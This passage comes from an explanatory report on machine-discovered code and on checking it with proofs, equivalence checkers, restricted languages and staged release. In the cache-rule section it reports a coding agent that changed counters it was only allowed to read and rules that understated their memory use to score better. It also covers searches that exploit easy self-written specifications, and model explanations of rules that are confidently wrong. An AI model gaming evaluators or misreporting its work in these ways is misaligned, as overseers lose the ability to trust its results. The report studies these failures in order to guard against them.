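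Unlike most of the other reports, the paper tests how well a rule holds up as the software changes. The researchers applied the rule to versions of the search program from four consecutive months, and the saving stayed between 5.75% and 5.95%. On more than ten other production programs, the average saving was 8.79%, slightly more than the 8.52% from a neural network that Google already used. Four months is a short time for a compiler rule, but results across several versions are better evidence than a single score.

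The paper also reports that more than 65% of the candidates in the search were invalid when the language model wrote complete rules. The share fell to 13% when the model left the numerical settings to a separate tuning program, which could try many values without rewriting the code.

One Gemini model, searching for an inlining rule that makes programs faster, stalled at a rule 2.4% slower than LLVM's. A newer model starting from scratch didn't beat LLVM in about a week either. The search succeeded only when the newer model continued from the older one's best rule, with a gain of 0.61%. Reporting only that gain would have made the method look much more dependable.

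The simplest discovery concerns register allocation, in which the compiler decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. LLVM uses an elaborate rule to decide which values to consider first. Magellan's rule gives every value the same priority, and the resulting program was only 0.15% slower. Chen and colleagues count this as matching the human rule. The result suggests that the elaborate rule achieves little on this workload, but anyone who wanted to remove it would first have to test many other programs.

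It is less clear how much of this Google uses. The May 2026 progress report mentions compiler strategies that made software nearly 9% smaller, which is probably the same result, but it doesn't state that the inlining rule is in regular use. *Add EvolutionInlineAdvisor* (Chen, 2025) proposes adding support for evolved rules to the public version of LLVM, but it contains only an empty frame that never inlines anything, so users would have to supply a rule themselves. *AI-PROPELLER* (Ananda, Gupta and Grossman, 2026) describes a similar search for rules that determine where a program's code sits in memory.

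### Two earlier cases

Operators were using machine-discovered changes before language models could write them. BarraCUDA is a free program that matches short pieces of DNA to a reference genome on a GPU. In 2015, William Langdon and colleagues used genetic programming to improve its source code, starting from a version that people had partly rewritten by hand. One kernel became more than 100 times as fast, and the whole program up to three times as fast on real human DNA data. The developers adopted the new version, and scientists downloaded it regularly.

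The large difference between the two figures is a useful warning for readers of reports about kernels. If a kernel takes up two thirds of a program's running time, even an infinitely fast replacement can make the program only three times as fast.

In 2017, Saemundur Haraldsson and colleagues described Janus Manager, a scheduling system for a rehabilitation centre in Iceland that generated repairs to its own code overnight. During the day, the system recorded any input that caused an error. After the last user logged out, it created tests from these records and used genetic programming to search for a change that would pass them. A developer looked at the proposed repairs in the morning and decided whether to use them.

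In a little over six months, the system fixed 22 faults. All of them had caused visible errors, and faults of that kind are the easiest to detect automatically. A wrong appointment that produced no error message would not have started a search. The repairs were also small changes to a program the developer already knew, so the morning review was much easier than understanding a complete discovered heuristic.

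### Failure rates and measures of understanding

Operators mostly publish their successes. Google's reports on AlphaEvolve don't give the number of searches that found nothing useful, winning programs that reviewers rejected, or winning programs that engineers withdrew after release. *KernelEvolve* lists an analysis of failures among its contributions, and Chen and colleagues describe searches that stalled, but a candidate that fails during a search is much less serious than a program that fails in production.

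A handful of successes can't establish a low failure rate. If an operator has released ten discovered programs and none has failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To bring that limit down to 1%, the operator would need about 300 releases without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the ten programs are a fair sample, but companies choose which results to announce. Google has a further reason to choose favourable ones because it sells AlphaEvolve.

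The reported gains are probably more reliable because operators can measure them directly, but a gain of 0.7% is smaller than a data centre's ordinary week-to-week changes in workload. The most convincing test would run the old and new rules at the same time on randomly chosen groups of machines. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the release confirmed the simulator's results, but they don't describe such a comparison.

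The evidence that engineers understand the code is weaker still. In these accounts, operators call their discovered code readable, and several explain it well, but none reports testing whether the engineers responsible for it understand it. Google could run such a test with very little effort by showing the Borg rule to the engineers who look after it and asking whether the rule would send a job to machine A or machine C. Anyone who relied on the variable names would probably choose A.

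## Proofs and equivalence checks in place of reading

Chip designers can check a machine-discovered circuit against a trusted one without knowing why it works. Engineers can sometimes do the same with software, by proving that a discovered program gives the same output as a known one, or that it has some property, for every input. People reading the code can't match that coverage. In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, readers missed a third of the faults in a single short method. However, a proof covers only the property that someone chose to prove.

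### An equivalence check on a small example

Suppose a search replaces x × 2 with x + x, where x is an 8-bit unsigned integer, a whole number from 0 to 255. Results above 255 start again from 0, so 200 × 2 gives 400 − 256 = 144. An engineer can check the replacement by running both versions on all 256 values. Checking every 64-bit value this way would take about 585 years at a billion values a second.

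An equivalence checker avoids this by working with formulas:

1. It represents each bit of the input by a symbol.
2. It writes each program's output as a formula in those symbols.
3. It searches for an input that makes the two outputs differ.
4. If it can show that there is none, the programs are equivalent. Otherwise it returns the input it found, called a counterexample.

In binary, x × 2 moves every bit one place to the left and puts a 0 on the right. To add x to itself, the computer adds two identical bits in each column. Two zeros leave 0 and carry 0, while two ones leave 0 and carry 1. Each column therefore holds only the carry from the column to its right, which equals that column's original bit. Every bit moves one place to the left, just as in x × 2, so x + x and x × 2 give the same result at any bit width.

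Automatic checkers usually search for a counterexample with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The solver may run out of time on a difficult formula, in which case the engineer still does not know whether a counterexample exists.

Now suppose the search replaces (x × 2) / 2 with x. The two are equal only for numbers up to 127, although the replacement looks obviously right. For x = 200, the original gives 144 / 2 = 72 and the replacement gives 200. An evaluator that tried only numbers below 128 would have passed the replacement. If the engineer adds the assumption that x is at most 127, the check succeeds, but someone then has to make sure that the assumption holds wherever the code runs, as with B ≤ C in AlphaDev's sorting routine.

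### STOKE, Alive2 and CryptOpt

Massalin had to read the programs that passed the superoptimizer's tests. STOKE, which Eric Schkufza and colleagues at Stanford described in 2013, uses a solver instead. It makes random changes to x86 machine code and scores each version by its estimated speed and by how many output bits are wrong on a few tests. STOKE sends only promising candidates to the solver, because proving equivalence takes far longer than running tests. When the solver finds a counterexample, STOKE adds it to the tests and continues. The original system handled only code without loops.

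Alive2 checks the optimisations in the LLVM compiler by comparing a program before and after each one. It allows the new program to differ where the old one had no defined result. In C, for example, signed integer overflow is undefined, so a compiler may replace (x × 2) / 2 with x when x is signed, but not when it is unsigned. In 2021, Nuno Lopes and colleagues reported that running Alive2 on LLVM's own test programs had revealed 47 new bugs, even though many experts had written and reviewed the compiler. Alive2 follows loops for only a limited number of iterations, so it can miss faults that appear only in later ones.

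The best case for trusting code that nobody reads comes from cryptography. *CryptOpt*, by Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, describes a search for machine code that multiplies and squares numbers modulo a large prime, operations that secure web connections depend on. Programmers often write this code by hand because compilers generate it poorly.

CryptOpt starts with a program from Fiat Cryptography, a system that turns a mathematical description into simple low-level code with a proof of correctness. CryptOpt translates this program into machine code, then repeatedly replaces an instruction or reorders operations. It times each new version on the actual processor and keeps it if it is no slower.

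At the end, a checker compares the fastest version with the original program. It runs both programs on symbols instead of values and records the expression each register holds. It gives expressions that must be equal the same number. For instance, it sorts the terms of a sum, so x + y + z and z + x + y get the same number. If the programs' final outputs have matching numbers, the programs are equivalent.

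Kuepper and colleagues also proved the checker correct in Coq, a proof assistant that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. A bug in the search can therefore waste time but can't get a wrong program past the checker. Users still have to trust Coq, the mathematical description and the model of how x86 instructions behave. With Alive2, they also have to trust an entire SMT solver.

Across nine primes and ten processors, the discovered code ran on average 1.74 times as fast as code from the GCC compiler and 1.40 times as fast as code from Clang. In another test, the search started from the C code of libsecp256k1, the library that Bitcoin uses, and produced programs that ran on average 1.04 times as fast as the library's hand-optimised machine code. The checker could not verify these programs because Fiat Cryptography had no matching program to compare them with. A reader could hardly tell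 them from the programs that the same search produced with a proof.

This success is due in large part to the kind of code being checked. Cryptographic arithmetic consists of long runs of exact integer operations with no branches that depend on the data. Schedulers and cache policies are full of such branches, and there is often no reference program whose output they should match.

### Rounding and parallel threads in GPU kernels

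For most GPU kernels, identical output is too strict a requirement. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 disappears in rounding, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Fast kernels routinely change the order of additions, so a check for identical bits would reject many good ones.

Researchers avoid this problem by treating the numbers as exact. Mirage, a 2025 system by Mengdi Wu and colleagues that searches for faster AI kernels, runs both programs on random inputs in arithmetic modulo a prime, which has no rounding. If the formulas differ, the results will very probably differ. The method covers only certain operations, and Mirage tests rounding errors separately. In November 2025, Kshitij Dubey and colleagues presented VOLTA, an equivalence checker for GPU kernels, and applied it to matrix multiplications and other AI operations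 that people, compilers and language models had optimised.

A proof in exact arithmetic can't rule out harmful rounding, so engineers would still have to test a proved kernel in the complete model.

Parallel execution is the other difficulty. If two threads each add 1 to a counter that holds 5, both may read 5 and write 6, so one addition is lost. This happens only when the steps interleave in certain ways, so a test can easily miss it. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a GPU runs thousands of threads. A checker can avoid going through every order by first proving that no thread writes to memory that another is using at the same time.

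ProofWright, which Bodhisatwa Chatterjee and colleagues described in 2025, uses language models to write proofs about code. It proved memory and thread safety for 74% of the model-written kernels for KernelBench's easiest level. It proved full equivalence only for some kernels that process each element separately, which are among the simplest.

Integer kernels are better candidates for proofs and equivalence checks because they have no rounding. An equivalence check that covered both prime numbers would have exposed the slightly wrong constant in Gemini's table-lookup kernel.

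### Proofs about compiled libraries

Engineers can also prove a single property of a program when there is no reference program to compare it with. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. People wrote these libraries, but the method doesn't need readable source code, so it could in principle work for machine-discovered programs too.

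The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed them random inputs to try to make them crash. The project converted each test into a specification. Passing a fuzz test shows only that the library didn't crash on the inputs tried, whereas the proof covers every input up to 64 MB. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions. At about 33 lines of proof per instruction, checking has to be automatic. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

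The proofs guarantee less than "123 secure libraries" might suggest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points and show that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. An image decoder that returned a black picture for every file could pass. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover problems with multithreading, dynamic linking or misbehaving hardware. They also apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, but the same library compiled for a laptop or phone is usually a different program.

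Other teams have worked on more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running under Linux. Leip points out that verifying machine code directly covers the output of any compiler as well as hand-written optimised machine code. This approach would suit code like CryptOpt's, which has no source program in an ordinary language.

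In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the machine code of the library behind the messaging service Signal. Among other properties, they proved that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a small program checked against a specification that people had approved. The result depends on about 26,000 lines that nobody has proved, which make up the specifications and the description of the processor. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours to read them, but a team could reuse the processor description for every later program.

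### Searches that produce code with a proof

A search can make the proof part of its score, so that only verified programs can get the top score. Samplawski and Cobb did this in *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation* (2026) for medical devices in a mobile care vehicle. The task was to translate readings from a pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, into a standard format for health records. Language models wrote candidate programs, and a theorem prover scored each program 1 if its output always had the right format and 0 otherwise.

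All ten runs succeeded. The first verified program took about ten minutes and cost 18 cents on average, and 37% of all candidates passed. Samplawski and Cobb describe the results as correct translations, but the example they print would be dangerous if a clinic used it unchanged. It gives every patient the identifier "Patient/example" and dates every reading 1 January 1970. The output format requires a patient ID and a time, but the oximeter's data contain neither, so the program fills in placeholders. The paper mentions no later step that replaces them.

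The program also ignores two fields that show whether the reading is valid and whether a finger is in the device. The oximeter can send either a saturation between 88 and 100 or the value 127, which presumably means it has no reading. The program copies 127 into the record as 127%. The program still passes the proof, because the output format accepts any number there.

The ten runs produced essentially the same program. The specification allows many valid translations, not just one as Samplawski and Cobb suggest. For example, a program that reported 98% for every patient would also have the right format. The programs more likely agree because the language models used the field names to select the sensible number to copy.

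In that study, at least, people supplied the two formats. The system in *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also writes the specification. From a request in English, a language model produces a C program and formal statements of what the program requires and guarantees. The system combines and revises these pairs in later rounds. A pair earns one point if the tool Frama-C accepts its syntax and another if Frama-C can prove that the program satisfies the statements. The search stops at the first pair with two points.

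In the best setup, 90.36% of the programs passed, compared with 85.36% for the best alternative method. The 68 tasks were small, and with one of the weaker models only 7.5% passed on the larger set of tasks. However, a pass shows only that the program matches a specification written by the same model. If the request is for the largest number in a list, the model might write the guarantee "the result is one of the numbers in the list", and a program that returns the first number would pass. The prompts ask the model to keep to the request, but the score doesn't measure whether it did. The search can exploit this gap, as it can with any evaluator, and an easy specification is also the quickest way to a proof.

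### The argument that proof can replace understanding

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and would then prefer that code to handmade code. It doesn't matter if the model makes mistakes in a proof, because a small, verified checker rejects every invalid one. For machine-discovered code, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

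1. People read code before release to find out whether it will do what they need.
2. A specification can state what they need.
3. People can judge the specification more reliably than they can judge the code.
4. If a checker accepts the proof, the code meets the specification on every allowed input.
5. So people who have approved the specification can release the code without understanding it.

The claim about the checker is the easiest to defend, provided that the model of the machine is accurate. A proof based on the wiring diagram of Thompson's evolved circuit would not have met this condition, because the circuit relied on effects that the diagram didn't show. Ordinary processors are much more predictable. The other premises hold for CryptOpt, where the task is one well-defined calculation with a mathematical description much shorter than the code, but they are harder to defend elsewhere.

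**The specification may be wrong.** *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) shows how easily this can go unnoticed. A language model had to formalise the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, including 3^(x+2) = 51. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5% of a system's formal statements were valid code but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. They work for a company that sells verification, but the example is easy to check by hand.

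Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty moves to the specification. But people can concentrate their effort there and test it. A team could try to prove that an obviously wrong program meets the specification, such as an oximeter translator that always reports 98%. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak. The team can also compare a verified program with existing software. In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. On more than 1.7 million random programs, Claude's interpreter agreed with the standard one 99.95% of the time. The 850 or so disagreements were known special cases, which the proof alone could not have revealed.

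When discovered code replaces a trusted program, the old program can serve as the specification, so nobody has to write one. But code proven equivalent to the old program will reproduce any bugs in it.

**A heuristic has no correct output.** Borg can reasonably put a job on any machine with enough room, so a checker has nothing to compare the discovered rule's choice with. A team can still prove limits on what a heuristic does, such as that a warehouse program never overloads a truck. Trying to prove that Borg's rule always returns a score would have revealed the possible division by zero.

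Engineers can sometimes prove a limit on how badly a heuristic can perform. Suppose a packing rule opens a new bin only when an item fits in none of the open ones. Any two bins then hold more than one bin's worth between them, because the first item in the later bin didn't fit in the earlier one. The bins are therefore more than half full on average, so the rule uses fewer than twice the minimum number. This holds however the rule chooses among the open bins, so nobody has to understand the choice. But FunSearch's rule and best fit differed by a few per cent, and this guarantee is too loose to establish an advantage of that size. Engineers still need held-out tests and measurements in use to do that.

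**Correct code can be slow or unfair.** Most of Gallego's fingerprinting kernels would have passed a proof of equivalence, because they were correct but slow on the held-out setting. A scheduler can likewise respect every memory limit and still leave a large job waiting indefinitely behind a stream of small ones.

A team can add such requirements to the specification, for example that no job waits while more than 1,000 later ones start. No rule can guarantee this if jobs arrive faster than the machines can finish them, so the proof would need an assumption about the workload, which may fail on a busy day. Running time is harder to handle because it depends on caches and other details that chip makers don't fully publish. CryptOpt measures it instead of predicting it. It is sensible to prove the output correct and measure the speed, but an operator has to repeat the measurements when the hardware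 or the inputs change.

Someone will have to change the code, but a proof applies to one exact program. A maintainer who changes a single instruction needs a new proof, and the old one gives little guidance on what to change.

Some machine-discovered code does not need manual editing. When a new processor comes out, engineers can run CryptOpt again and check the new machine code automatically, much as programmers change their source code and recompile it without reading the compiler's output. This works well if the requirement is stable and the search and the check both take little computation to repeat. A scheduler's requirements tend to change, such as when a company buys machines with a new kind of chip. Someone then has to revise the specification and the evaluator, and the next search may produce a very different program.

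A proof can help during a failure even if nobody understands the code. If a proof shows that the code translating the oximeter's data always produces correctly formatted records, an engineer who finds a badly formatted one can look for the cause elsewhere, such as in a device that sent data outside its declared range. But if the record is well formatted and belongs to the wrong patient, the proof doesn't help, and the engineer has to read the program.

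## Limits on the search and checks before release

Few heuristics are suited to a full proof, so operators need other safeguards. Researchers have tested ways to limit what a search can write and to make its results easier to understand. Most steps around release are based on ordinary engineering practice, with little direct evidence from machine-discovered code.

### Three designs for cache rules

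The best rule for choosing what to discard from a full cache depends on the workload. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) tested 17 established rules on 106 recordings of storage traffic, and no rule was best on even half of them. A search can find a rule for each workload, but then people have many more rules to check.

The researchers compared designs that gave the search different amounts of freedom, using a cache simulator and ten recordings from the same collection. In the freest design, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the whole rule, including the notes it keeps about each object. Each rule has to include a figure for the size of these notes in bytes, because they share the cache with the data. In several rules, including the best one, this figure was 16 bytes per object, but the notes took up as much as 40. With 100-byte objects, a 1-million-byte cache would then hold 8,620 objects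 when only 7,142 should fit. Such a rule scores well partly because it has a larger cache than the rules it is compared with.

The researchers also let a coding agent explore the simulator's code and write ten rules. Four of them changed counters that rules are only allowed to read. One had a bug that released the same memory twice, which can crash a program or corrupt its data. No test triggered the bug because it was in the code for deleting a particular object on request, and the evaluator only used rules to choose objects to evict.

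Both approaches found rules that beat FIFO, which throws out the oldest object. After the researchers corrected the memory claims, the first approach's best rule beat FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66%. The agent's best rule beat it by 0.2% to 23%. The paper's appendix gives quite different ranges, so these figures are only a rough guide.

In the narrowest design, a standard rule called LRU picked eight candidates, and the model's code only chose which of them to evict. (LRU evicts the object that has gone longest without a request.) None of the resulting rules had memory errors, but even the best one improved little on LRU. It beat FIFO by 0.05% to 7.76%, while LRU alone beat FIFO by 0.04% to 7.53%. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* reports a related effect in mathematical searches, where changing what the search could write raised the best results for both simple and elaborate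 methods.

### How Vulcan and Anvil work

Vulcan, the researchers' own system, is less restrictive. The search writes a function that scores each object, and the cache evicts the object with the lowest score. People write the surrounding code, which took 74 lines for the cache. The function can't access the memory accounts or the simulator's counters, so it can't falsify them. If it needs history, such as an average over recent requests, it calls a tool that people have already checked. The search chooses which tools to use, so developers still have to count the memory those tools use.

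The search has to write the function in Anvil, a small language based on C++ that leaves out the features behind memory errors and endless loops. Anvil has no pointers or arrays, so a rule can't access the wrong part of memory. A rule can't request new memory either, so it can't leak memory or release it twice. Anvil has no recursion and every loop has a limit, so every rule finishes. Anvil's compiler rejects any program that breaks these restrictions and translates the rest into C.

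Engineers call this safety by construction. The guarantees hold for every program the language allows, so nobody has to prove them for each rule. They depend on the compiler and the ready-made tools being correct, but people need to check those only once.

Anvil guarantees that a rule will finish, but not that it will be fast or make good decisions. It also doesn't prevent division by zero. Dwivedula and colleagues print a simplified rule for storage traffic at Meta that divides by the time between an object's arrival and its latest request. If the two times are the same, the divisor is zero. The full rule has 50 lines and may check for this, but Anvil doesn't require it to. Anvil also allows conditions such as "if the size is 4,096", which a rule can use to single out test data.

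The researchers compared Vulcan directly with free search on a different task, scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. With machines in one region, Vulcan's rule saved about 1.7 times as much money as the best rule from free search. With machines in several regions, it saved about 7% less than the best free-search rule. The restrictions therefore seem to reduce performance only slightly, though two comparisons on one task aren't enough to show that this holds for other tasks.

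There is no such comparison for caches, because Vulcan's main tests used different recordings. Its rules beat all nine established rules in two of 32 settings and were among the best three in 13. On one Twitter recording, 35.4% of requests missed the cache under a Vulcan rule, compared with 73.4% under SIEVE, a recent human-designed rule. But Vulcan's rules took 13.4 times as long to run as LRU on average, which could matter on a busy server.

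A simple check on the output can close other gaps. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules for choosing which parts of a long text a language model keeps in its working memory. A rule that kept everything would lose no information but save no memory. The system therefore rejects as invalid any output that does not contain exactly the permitted number of entries.

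### Simplicity during and after the search

AlphaEvolve's optional grade for simplicity can also filter out programs that fall below a set standard. Novikov and colleagues switched off several other parts of AlphaEvolve to measure what each contributed, but didn't do this for the simplicity grade.

Experiments with other systems offer some support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Meta-SR*, had a language model write code that picks parents for genetic programming. Without control on length, the code grew over generations while the best score stalled. They report that controlling the growth improved readability and results. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) also found that repeated prompting tends to produce more complex code, and that the added complexity sometimes made the code perform worse.

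A moderate preference for simple code may therefore leave the search unharmed or even help it, although Nordin and Banzhaf's length penalty kept their search from finding the best solution. The benefit to readers is less clear, since length and similar measures predicted understanding poorly in the experiments with people. A language model's grades might predict it better, but a team would have to compare them with how well engineers answer questions about the code.

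Helmuth and colleagues' experiments on Push programs give stronger support for simplifying the winning program after the search, but a team has to repeat the held-out tests on the simplified version.

### Generated explanations and prediction tests

A language model can explain a discovered rule in seconds, but the explanation may be wrong. In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) evolve rules for scheduling jobs on factory machines and have ChatGPT describe them in plain language. They assess the explanations informally and report no test with readers.

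The published example contains unacknowledged errors. ChatGPT describes one rule as using slack, the time a job can wait without missing its deadline, but neither slack nor the due date appears in the rule. A manager who trusted this explanation would expect the rule to respond to deadlines. ChatGPT describes another rule as balancing waiting time, job weight and remaining work, but doesn't point out that part of this rule multiplies by a queue length minus itself, which is always zero.

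Prediction tests can expose such errors. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a way to test language models' explanations of their own answers. A reader predicts the model's answer to a new question, first without the explanation and then with it. If the predictions improve, the explanation has helped. For a cache rule, an engineer could look at several full caches and predict which object the rule will evict from each, before and after reading the explanation, and then run the rule to check the predictions.

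The first round matters because a useless explanation would look good if the reader could already guess the answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model acting as the reader can guess them without using the explanation.

Studies of models' explanations of their own behaviour have had mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that these explanations help others predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), ordinary explanations did not help. Explanations from specially trained models helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. A wrong explanation of a discovered rule could mislead an expert reviewer in the same way.

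In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) applied a stricter test to formulas found by a search. One language model described a formula in words, and a second rebuilt it from the description alone. A program then compared the two formulas on 200 random inputs. If they differed too much, the first model wrote a more detailed description, with up to five levels of detail. A description passed in 84% of 250 runs, and in 62% of runs on the hardest dataset.

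The formulas had at most 17 parts, the same small model played both roles, and no people took part. The most detailed descriptions went through the formula term by term, which may be accurate without helping anyone understand the idea behind it. Random inputs can also miss rare cases. If a special branch affects one input in a thousand, 200 random inputs have an 82% chance of missing it.

A rule can have an accurate explanation and still be a bad rule. On one dataset, descriptions passed the test in 90% of runs even though the formulas fitted the data badly. However, the test doesn't reduce performance, and it took about five minutes per run on an ordinary computer.

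### Rewriting the idea by hand

An engineer can also work out the idea behind a discovered program and write a new program based on it. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) did this with two of FunSearch's packing rules.

The first rule packs items of size 20 to 100 into bins of size 150, and the researchers found it fairly easy to understand. It is a long list of conditions, but ten of its 25 lines never affect the result for these items. If an item would leave a gap of 7 or less in any bin, the rule picks the fullest of those bins. Otherwise it picks a bin that would have more than 21 left over. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15, for example, would stay empty.

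The second rule, for a different mix of sizes, was much harder to understand. It subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out its behaviour from the code, so they ran it next to a standard rule and compared the two item by item. They found that it avoids leaving gaps smaller than about 20, a number that appears nowhere in the code. They concluded that they had studied it much as they would a black box, although Romera-Paredes and colleagues had reported that discovered programs tend to be easy to interpret.

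Both rules turned out to share one idea, which Herrmann and Pallez rewrote with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

1. If an item would leave a gap of at most *a*, put it in the bin it fits most tightly.
2. Otherwise, put it in a bin where it leaves a gap larger than *b*.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

With the best values of *a* and *b* for each mix of sizes, the new rule did 0.71% better than FunSearch's first rule and 0.12% better than its second. Finding these values took minutes on a laptop. Rewriting did not reduce performance here, and it produced a rule that people can explain and adjust. The researchers admit that knowing a better rule existed probably helped them find it. Bin packing is also a simple problem, and a fast GPU kernel may have no comparably simple idea behind it.

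Their analysis also showed where the rule fails, which the original explanation had not. With fewer than about 90 items, FunSearch's first rule did worse on average than best fit, because it keeps space open for later items and a short list has too few to fill that space.

### Records, trial runs and fallback

A team should keep the evaluator and the full search record, since repeating the search would probably give different programs. Pelleriti and colleagues saved the programs, scores, prompts, error messages and whatever they needed to run the evaluator again, and they left out any search that they couldn't rerun. Their replay and tuning experiments depended on these records, which is experimental support for keeping them. Keeping them requires only storage.

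Keeping the old version lets a team return to it quickly if the new one fails. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design for a security system that logs which version of its decision policy took each action and lets operators replace a bad version by changing one setting. The paper does not test whether this works under pressure. A team should also keep testing the old version, since changes elsewhere in the system can break it.

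Before release, engineers can run the new rule alongside the old one, giving both the same inputs but acting only on the old one's decisions. For a cache, this takes fairly little storage, because the trial cache can store the names and sizes of objects without their contents. A scheduler is harder to test this way because, once the old rule has placed a job, nobody can observe how the machines would have filled up under the new rule, so engineers need a simulator as well.

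The only support for parallel running of discovered code is advice. Novikov and colleagues' account of the Borg rule doesn't mention a parallel run, a staged release, an automatic fallback or a named owner, though Google may have used all of them. Parallel running takes extra computing power during the trial but doesn't slow the finished rule.

In a gradual rollout, a team first applies the new rule to perhaps 1% of its servers and automatically returns them to the old rule if errors or delays pass a set threshold. This limits the damage while the team learns how the rule behaves, but it delays the savings. The support for gradual rollouts is again mostly advice.

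The experiments on automatic fallback come from robotics. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) proves an upper limit on the risk that a robot switches to its backup plan too late. The strongest form of the guarantee holds only if conditions stay as they were when the researchers collected their data, and a change in workload would break that assumption. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm can stop a robot arm, but the arm then leaves its task unfinished until someone updates its policy. A cache, by contrast, can keep working after an alarm by returning to its old rule.

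The alarm has to allow for repeated checking. If a monitor runs a test every hour, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the results are independent, it has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a day. Anytime-valid methods keep the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the monitor checks. Even then, as *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) points out, a safeguard can act only on information it observes and events it controls.

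Someone also has to be responsible for the rule after release. Dwivedula and colleagues leave open when to start a new search and how to switch from one rule to another, so a person has to make those decisions. No experiment supports the advice to name an owner. The closest report from an operator is about Janus Manager, whose developer decided each morning which evolved repairs to use. Having an owner takes staff time but does not reduce performance. The owner should be able to pass a prediction test on the rule.

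The owner should repeat the held-out tests when the workload changes. When Herrmann and Pallez changed the item sizes in their experiments, FunSearch's rules proved unreliable, and on one mix the second rule did so badly that its results didn't fit on the graph. The two-number rule still worked well after they adjusted *a* and *b*. Retesting needs fresh data and some computing time, but it doesn't slow the rule.

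### One cache rule from search to release

Imagine a video service that keeps popular clips in caches near its viewers. Its present rule is LRU, which answers 60% of requests from the cache. A search that uses one day's requests finds a rule that answers 66%. The rule evicts the clip with the lowest score, where

score = (requests ÷ hours in the cache) ÷ log₂(size in MB)

and the clip's first hour counts as 1. The rule also triples the score of any clip of exactly 4 MB, because the clips of a popular series that day were this size.

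The service uses an interface like Vulcan's, so the rule can't misreport its memory use or run forever. The interface allows both the formula and the special treatment of 4 MB clips.

The engineers test the new rule on a held-out day from another month, after the series has ended. LRU again answers 60% of requests, but the new rule answers only 62%. When they find and delete the 4 MB condition, the new rule answers 64%. A simplifier finds nothing more to remove, because every part of the formula affects the test results.

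According to a language model's explanation, the rule keeps small clips that many people request. An engineer who has read only this explanation predicts that a popular 0.5 MB clip will stay in the cache. But log₂(0.5) is −1, so the clip has a negative score and the cache evicts it first. For a clip of exactly 1 MB, the rule divides by zero. The tests missed both problems because every clip from the two recorded days was at least 2 MB.

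The engineer rewrites the formula to divide by log₂(1 + size), which is positive for clips of any size. The new version still answers 64% of requests on the held-out day.

Next, the service runs the rule alongside LRU for two weeks. After a football match, one clip gets 100,000 requests in ten hours and then almost none. To save time, the cache recalculates a clip's score only when someone requests it, as Vulcan's cache does. The clip therefore keeps its score, based on 10,000 requests an hour, long after viewers have lost interest. As such clips pile up, the new rule falls behind LRU.

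Reading the formula wouldn't reveal this fault, because it comes from how the rule and the cache work together. Recalculating every score hourly isn't enough to fix it, since the clip would take 200 hours to fall level with one of the same size that gets a steady 500 requests an hour. So the engineers also change the formula to count only the past day's requests, and repeat the tests.

The trial ran on a spare machine, so it couldn't show whether the rule would slow video delivery. When the service tries the rule on 1% of its servers, responses slow in the evening, and the monitor returns those servers to LRU. The engineers then have the cache compare a small random sample of clips at each eviction instead of keeping all of them in order. Dwivedula and colleagues used sampling to cut one rule's running time from 15 times that of FIFO to 5 times. The second attempt goes well, and the service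 extends the rule to 10% of its servers, then half, then all.

A fault affecting clips in less common languages gets through every step. Each of these clips gets few requests, so the rule evicts most of them, and their viewers wait longer than before. The monitor misses this because it checks only averages, and the overall share of requests answered from the cache has gone up. Unless someone thought to measure each language separately, the owner may first hear about the problem from complaints.

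## Production failures and the rules for critical software

As of early December 2026, no operator or investigator has publicly tied an outage to machine-discovered code, but two well-documented failures of other software raise similar problems. In 2012, a trading firm accidentally switched on a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. In 2025, a fast approximation gave wrong answers that an AI company's tests didn't catch. In both cases, code that had seemed harmless failed when engineers changed something around it.

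### Knight Capital

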